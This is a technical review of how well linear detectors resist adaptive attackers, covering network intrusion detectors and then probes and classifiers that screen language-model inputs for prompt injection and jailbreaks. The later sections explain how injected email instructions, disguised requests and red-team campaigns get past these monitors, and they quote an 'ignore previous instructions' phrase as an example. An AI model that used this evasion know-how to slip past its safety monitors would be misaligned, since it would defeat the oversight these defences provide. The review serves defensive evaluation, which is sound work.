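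The averages hide large differences between attack families. All four detectors caught unseen distributed denial-of-service attacks, probably because these resemble the ordinary denial-of-service attacks still in the training data. XGBoost caught only 10% of unseen port scans and 4% of unseen password-guessing attacks. Results also varied with the random sample used. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans with two of the samples and about a quarter with the other three.

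Zaro addresses several possible objections. Weighting families by their number of flows, instead of equally, still leaves a gap of 15 to 57 points. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows had arithmetically inconsistent features, such as a byte rate that didn't match the flow's size and duration, but recalculating the dependent features made little difference. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, three of the detectors caught at least 96% of altered attacks, but only 83%, 71% and 29% of new ones.

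The result for the two tree-based detectors is particularly solid because Zaro tested up to 200 flows per family with an exact method, which either finds a successful change or proves that none exists. With shifts of up to 0.2, the method proved that at least 99.8% of the flows could not evade the random forest. This guarantee covers only the permitted changes to feature vectors. The attacks on the neural networks came with no such proof, so better attacks might succeed more often.

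The study is a single-author preprint. The author used an AI assistant to write and run the experiment code, but published the code and the results of every run. Both collections come from the same institute. None of the four detectors is linear, so the percentages don't directly measure how linear detectors perform.

How far a known attack is from the boundary gives no information about which side a different attack will fall on. Detector A still flags the attack scoring 3.0 after any single switch, but a new kind of attack that has only features 4 and 5, each with a weight of 0.3, scores −0.4 and goes undetected without any modification.

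### Why a random forest collapsed in another study

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about random forests. Their random forest was 99.98% accurate on ordinary traffic from smart devices. When an attack shifted the features by 0.01 standard deviations, its accuracy fell to 26.8%, while one of their neural networks was still 95.5% accurate. They attributed the drop to the sharp thresholds in decision trees and recommended neural networks.

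The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | Zaro | Raj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features the attack could change | 42 of 82 | all 30 |
| Scale | standardised logarithms | standardised raw values |
| Attack on the random forest | direct search and exact method | transferred from a neural network |
| Flows altered | attacks only | attacks and benign traffic |
| Measure | detection at 1% false positives | accuracy over 12 classes |

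The attack method can't explain the collapse, because the more damaging attack was the weaker kind. Raj and colleagues computed their changes on a neural network and then tested them on the forest. When Zaro did the same, the forest still caught nearly all the attacks, even with shifts of 0.5.

The choice of features is a more likely explanation. Raj and colleagues' 30 features included a flow's identification code, port numbers and timestamp. A forest can learn from timestamps when each simulated attack took place, which works perfectly when the data are split at random. If the standard deviation of the timestamps were one day, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations would move a flow by about 14 minutes, possibly enough to place it outside the time window of a short attack. In Zaro's study, the detectors were not given addresses, ports or timestamps, and the attacker could not change 40 of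 the features. Zaro suggests that the trees relied largely on those 40, but did not test this.

The difference in scale makes the attack budgets hard to compare, and a budget of 0.01 can allow a larger change than one of 0.2. Suppose most flows carry about 1,000 bytes, but a few large downloads raise the standard deviation to 1,000,000. On the raw scale, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations adds 10,000 bytes, which makes an ordinary flow 11 times as large. On Zaro's logarithmic scale, a shift of 0.2 typically less than doubles a feature.

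The 26.8% accuracy is also ambiguous. It counts a port scan labelled as another kind of scan as an error, although the detector would still have raised an alarm. It is also close to the share of benign flows in the test data, 26.9%, so the forest may have labelled nearly everything benign. The F1 score is consistent with that explanation, but the paper also says the classification of benign traffic failed, which contradicts it.

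Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks would produce broken packets. Their result shows that a forest can depend on fragile features, but Zaro's exact search shows that thresholds in decision trees do not inevitably make a detector easy to evade. Neither study varied the features, the scale and the data one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

### Tests of linear detectors on network data

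Good recent tests of linear detectors on network flows are hard to find. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 include linear models, but neither attacked them directly or limited the changes to those an attacker could make.

*SHIELD-IDS* (Zaman and Shahzad, 2026) tested logistic regression and an SVM, among other detectors, on CIC-IDS2017. Zaman and Shahzad computed one attack on a neural network and another on a random forest, then tested all the detectors on the altered flows. Logistic regression was 69.4% accurate on ordinary data and 86.0% accurate "under attack". An attack should not improve a detector, so the two figures probably come from different mixtures of traffic.

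Under attack, the SVM had an accuracy of 86.5%, a precision of 74.8% and an F1 score of 0.802. A program that gave every flow the same label would get exactly these figures if 86.5% of the flows belonged to that class and the scores were averaged in proportion to class size. The figures for logistic regression are nearly the same. Both models may therefore have stopped distinguishing attacks from benign traffic, even though their accuracy remained high.

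In *BERTector*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested what they describe as a linear regression model on NSL-KDD, an older dataset. Its accuracy fell from 93.9% on ordinary data to between 60.7% and 81.7% when they added four kinds of random noise. They present the noise as interference by an attacker, but random noise can greatly understate the damage an attacker could do. In Zaro's stress test, random shifts of 0.5 left the detection rate of 1D-CNN at 96.7%, while deliberately chosen shifts of the same size cut it to 18.7%.

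Floris and colleagues' ModSecurity experiment is still better evidence about linear intrusion detectors than either of these, because its attacker adapted to each detector and rewrote working attacks. But it covers database commands in web requests, not network flows.

This gap would be cheap to fill, since a linear detector needs no elaborate search. If an attacker can shift each feature in a set S by up to ε, the lowest score it can reach is

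f(x) − ε · Σ|wₖ|, summed over the features in S

as long as the features can move freely. If detector A's attacker controlled only features 6 to 10, whose absolute weights add up to 4.0, the attack scoring 3.0 would need a shift of 0.75, compared with 0.375 when it controls everything. Real flow features depend on one another, which takes options away from the attacker. The formula therefore gives a detection rate that no attack within the budget can push lower.

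### What a sound evaluation reports

An evaluation that avoids these problems would report:

- the version of the data, the number of copies removed, and any features that might identify the test network
- results on data recorded after the training data and, if possible, on a different network
- the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, along with the number of false alerts per day at realistic traffic levels
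- separate results for altered attacks and for families of attack absent from training
- what the attacker knows, how many queries it can make and which features it can change
- the results of every run, as well as the average

An evaluation should also test whether the attack works properly. A larger attack budget should never do less damage than a smaller one, an attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as one with a single step, and chosen changes should do far more damage than random ones. If any of these conditions fails, the attack is probably faulty.

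The most informative result is a curve of detection rate against attacker effort. For a linear detector, an engineer can draw this curve from one calculation per attack. Suppose detector A faces five attacks with scores of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the attacker again controls only features 6 to 10. To evade detection, the attacks need shifts of just over 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The detector catches all five when shifts are limited to 0.1, three when they are limited to 0.3, and two when they are limited to 0.6.

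Zaro's results show what a single point on the curve can leave out. The table gives detection rates under the attack that queries the detector's score.

| Largest shift | Typical change to a feature | Random forest | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | × 1.2 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | × 1.4 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | × 1.9 | 99.8% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | × 5 | 99.8% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

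Testing only up to 0.1 would have made the three detectors look almost equally robust. The last row matters only if an attacker can feasibly change its traffic fivefold.

For that reason, the best measure of effort is what the attacker loses. For a program that guesses passwords, the curve could show the detection rate against guesses per hour. If avoiding detection forces the program to slow from 1,000 guesses an hour to 10, the detector has cut the program's speed by 99%, even though the evasion succeeded.

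## Do linear detectors of attacks on language models hold up?

Linear detectors are a useful first check on inputs to language models, but the evidence doesn't support relying on one alone. Detectors that count words can't tell an attack from an honest message with the same vocabulary. Those that use the model's internal activations do much better, but their results depend heavily on how engineers combine the scores of individual words. The largest tests with adaptive attackers covered whole systems, so they are weaker evidence about the linear part.

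These detectors look for two kinds of attack. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, such as an email it is summarising. In misuse, the user is the attacker and asks for help with something harmful, often in a form designed to get past the model's refusal training (a jailbreak).

### Detectors that count words

The simplest linear detector for text works like a spam filter, where each feature is a word or a short run of characters. Character runs help with misspellings, because a misspelt word keeps most of the original's features. TF-IDF, a common weighting, multiplies a term's frequency in the text by a factor that is larger for terms found in fewer texts. An SVM or logistic regression then learns a weight for each term, usually with an L2 penalty.

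Suppose a detector records only which words are present. It gives "ignore" a weight of 1.2, "previous" 0.8 and "instructions" 1.0, and the bias b is −2. An injected command to ignore all previous instructions scores 1.0 and is flagged. A harmless email asking a colleague to ignore the previous message because the instructions have changed gets the same score and is also flagged. An attack worded as an ordinary request may contain none of the three words, in which case it scores −2 and is missed.

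McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared word-based detectors with one that used activations. The detectors were meant to flag any conversation in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, which is a broader target than attacks. The best of several word-based designs, an SVM on TF-IDF features, did much worse than the activation detector. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because word-based detectors depend on telltale words, and the researchers had used a word-count classifier to remove training examples that such words gave away.

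A public contest showed how much the wording of honest and malicious emails overlaps. Participants tried to plant instructions in an email so that an AI assistant would send a message its user hadn't asked for. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report that text classifiers caught only 60% to 68% of attacks, because ordinary business email also contains instructions. A language model prompted as a judge caught 99.4%. Microsoft hasn't disclosed the design of Prompt Shield, the text classifier deployed in the contest, and it may not be linear. But a detector that only counts words would face the same overlap and also ignore word order.

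Regularisation can't fix this, just as it can't stop close mimicry in Android apps. The detector needs different features.

### Detectors that use activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which reflect both the token and the text before it. A linear probe uses these activations as features and gives token t, with activations xₜ, the score w·xₜ + b. McKenzie and colleagues probed Llama-3.3-70B, which has 8,192 activations per token in each layer.

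A linear probe can use a model's activations to distinguish an instruction from a mention of one. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, trained a logistic regression probe to detect "task drift", which happens when a document changes what the model takes its task to be. They recorded the activations after the model read the user's request and again after it read the document, and used the difference as features. In one test, a question was phrased as an instruction in some documents and worked naturally into the text in others. On a small model, a probe of an early layer had an area under the curve of 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5, and a probe of a later layer reached 0.997.

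Probes are popular because they reuse activations the model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that probing every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The saving can be smaller in practice. The task-drift probe needed two extra passes through the model because it used an extra prompt to bring out the model's representation of its task, although preliminary tests without the prompt worked about as well.

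Training also takes little data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used only 3,175 examples to train probes on Gemini, Google's language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used weight decay, but with their settings, its standard form shrinks the weights by only about 0.03% over the whole of training. Stopping after 1,000 steps probably limited the weights more, because the training algorithm, AdamW, seldom moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step. At a rate of 0.0001, 1,000 steps move a weight by about 0.1 at most.

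That limit resembles Sec-SVM's cap on each weight, but there is less reason to expect it to help here. Changing one word alters thousands of activations at once, and by the dual-norm argument, an L2 or L1 penalty should work better against such dense attacks. Even that argument assumes the attacker can move the activations freely. The main experiments on these probes vary the training loss, the layers and the way of combining token scores, so they don't show which penalty makes evasion hardest.

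### Results on familiar and unfamiliar data

The task-drift probe was trained on encyclopedia paragraphs with harmless extra tasks inserted. On translation tasks like some of those in training, its area under the curve was 0.999 at the best layers. On jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks, all absent from training, the area was 0.996, compared with 0.988 for Prompt Shield and 0.974 for Meta's Prompt Guard.

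A harder, non-public collection of about 13,000 examples included longer documents, more languages and application data. The probe's area under the curve fell to 0.934 on this collection, below the 0.959 of Prompt Shield, which had been trained on similar data. Retraining the probe on such data raised its area to 0.989. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured the area over all possible thresholds, so these results don't give a detection rate at a low false-positive rate.

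The high-stakes detector had an average area under the curve above 0.91 on six datasets unlike its synthetic training data. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe found only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model classifier found 55%. The best probe was not quite linear, because it used a second learned vector to weight each token. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models they tested could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved the probe significantly.

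Anthropic's probe did better at a stricter threshold. It used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and monitored both requests and answers. The test data were about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attempts came from red-teamers, people recruited to attack the system, none of whom had contributed to the training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe beat a small language-model classifier and almost matched one about three times as large, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

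### One score from many tokens

A probe gives every token a score, so engineers need a rule for combining the scores into one decision. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 100-token message contain a harmful request and score 6 each, and the rest score −1. The average is −0.3, so a detector that averages all the scores raises no alarm. A detector that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens gets 6 and flags the message.

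The second rule causes more false alarms in long texts. If one in 100,000 harmless ten-token stretches scores too high by chance, a harmless 900,000-token prompt with 90,000 separate stretches has about a 59% chance of setting off the alarm.

Kramár and colleagues found both problems in real data. The table compares a linear probe that averages token scores, a linear probe that takes the peak of a moving average, the nonlinear probe they selected for further tests, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify inputs.

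| | Linear, average | Linear, peak | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless short requests flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
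| Attacks over several messages missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model, missed | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The two linear probes did about equally well on short requests, so a developer who tested only those would have had little reason to prefer either. On long prompts, the averaging probe missed nearly every attack, while the peak probe flagged more than an eighth of the harmless prompts. The percentages for harmless security conversations are consistent with a set of only 61, so they are rough.

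Using the highest token score gives a probe part of the protection of a monotone detector. In a model that processes text from left to right, later text can't change the activations of earlier tokens, so adding text at the end can't lower the peak. Text placed before a request can still change the request's activations. As with monotone detectors, a drawback is that harmless context after a suspicious passage can't cancel it.

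The table probably understates how well a linear probe can perform. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned their training settings for much larger probes. On twelve other datasets, their linear probe had a median area under the curve of 0.81, while an earlier team's logistic regression on the same model reached 0.94.

Anthropic's probe avoids some of these errors through training. During training, its score at each point is the average over the latest 16 tokens:

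z̄ₜ = (1/16) · Σ (w·xₖ + b), summed over the latest 16 tokens

Training labels apply to whole exchanges, so a harmless opening is labelled "harmful" if the exchange later becomes harmful, and ordinary training would push up its score. Cunningham and colleagues weight the loss at each point in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the score at that point. A point with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. This loss barely penalises the probe for giving a harmless opening a low score, but heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. Averaging the scores and weighting the loss each lowered the share of successful attacks, and together they worked best.

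### Why the minimum-change formula doesn't count words

The minimum-change formula still gives the smallest change in activations that would bring a token's score to zero. But the attacker controls only the text, and the formula doesn't give the number of words they must alter. Adding "not" to a sentence can change its activations a great deal, while replacing "large" with "big" may barely affect them.

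This is an extreme form of the problem of side-effect features, because changing a word alters nearly every activation of the tokens after it. An attacker can't choose these changes independently, and some sets of activations probably correspond to no text.

In principle, a defender could prove that a probe is robust by finding a limit on how far any permitted edit can move the activations, then showing that no change within that limit evades the probe. But the limit would have to cover every rewording that keeps the attacker's meaning. If it were too loose, it would also include changes that no text could cause, and the proof could fail even for a robust probe.

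The attacker must also keep the request clear enough for the model to follow. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that an instruction too subtle for their probe to detect may also be too subtle for the model to follow. This may limit some attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will hold up. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge research showing that attackers with access to a model's internals can defeat linear probes.

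Disguising a request can also make the answer less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Why probes are paired with a larger classifier

Developers make a probe's false alarms less disruptive by sending suspicious inputs to a larger classifier instead of refusing them, an arrangement called a cascade. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from a smaller language model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Refusing everything above the probe's threshold would have produced about 110 times as many refusals.

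The second decision also uses the probe. Anthropic's system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives an exchange 4 and the classifier gives it −2, the total is 1.3, so the system may still catch an attack that misleads only the classifier. On recorded attacks, the larger classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with those of another language-model classifier. This helps explain why combining the probe with the classifier worked better than combining two language models.

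The main benefit of Anthropic's probe was that it required less computation. An earlier cascade first passed all traffic through a small language model, which accounted for about 77% of the computation. Replacing that model with a probe cut the total by a factor of about eight.

The probe's effect on refusals is less clear. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's original system, reported 0.38% more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and 23.7% more computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with that 0.38%. However, their version of the older system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate systems without a probe refused less than 0.04%. With the probe, the system needed much less computation, but there is no sign that the probe reduced refusals.

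In another cascade, Kramár and colleagues used the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of inputs to Gemini gave a lower error than either detector alone, but the error bars were wide and the researchers chose this operating point from test results. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases nearest the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two scores. Sending 40% of conversations to one 8-billion-parameter classifier worked about as well as using it on all of them. Adding the probe to their strongest classifier, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, reduced computation but didn't improve its best result.

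A cascade that allows everything below the probe's threshold can't catch an attack that the probe misses. If the probe forwards 98% of attacks and the larger classifier catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. A perfect larger classifier would raise this only to 98%. Engineers can lower the probe's threshold because its alarms lead to a second check, but the probe's robustness still limits the whole system.

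### Tests with adaptive attackers

Several tests described as adaptive or adversarial gave the attacker little chance to respond to the linear probe. Abdelnabi and colleagues wrote two attacks against task-drift detection, and both failed, but they measured the result with a neural version of the probe. McKenzie and colleagues wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand and found that single words could mislead their detector. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit until they removed the word "emergency".

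The "adaptive red teaming" attacks in the Gemini study were also weaker than their name suggests, because a language model rewrote each request only once, with no feedback from the probe. The averaging probe still missed almost half of the rewritten requests, and an attacker who could adjust to the probe's outputs might do better. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

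The email contest was a much stronger test because its 839 participants knew how the defences worked, learned which parts of each attempt had succeeded, and faced no penalty for failure. The task-drift probe was one of the five defences. The organisers had calibrated it and the other classifiers to flag fewer than 5% of harmless examples. Participants made 461,640 submissions. About 29,000 distinct prompts made the assistant misuse its email tool, and about 3,000 of those also evaded the defence in place.

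These totals combine all the defences, so they don't show how robust the linear probe was on its own. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that combining defences significantly reduced the attackers' success, and that the language-model judge took five to six times as many attempts to evade as the text classifiers. Older benchmarks also turned out to be weak tests. A Meta model trained to resist prompt injection had let through fewer than 5% of their attacks, but it let through 32% of the contest's.

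Anthropic's live test covered its complete cascade. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts, looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. Anthropic counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions. The red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight questions.

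This is also indirect evidence about the probe, because the cascade allows whatever the probe doesn't escalate. If the red-teamers had found a reliable way to stay below the probe's threshold and still get useful answers, they would have defeated the system. But the count leaves out methods that worked on only a few questions, and Claude's own refusals may have stopped some attacks that the probe missed.

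Cunningham and colleagues report the lowest rate of vulnerabilities for this system, at 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the cascade without a probe and 0.019 for the older system. The 0.005 figure is based on a single discovery. At the rate of the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one discovery about 48% of the time, and at the older system's rate, about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent and the earlier rates as exact. The test therefore gives no clear evidence that adding the probe made the cascade more robust, but it suggests that replacing a language model with a linear probe as the first stage caused no large loss.
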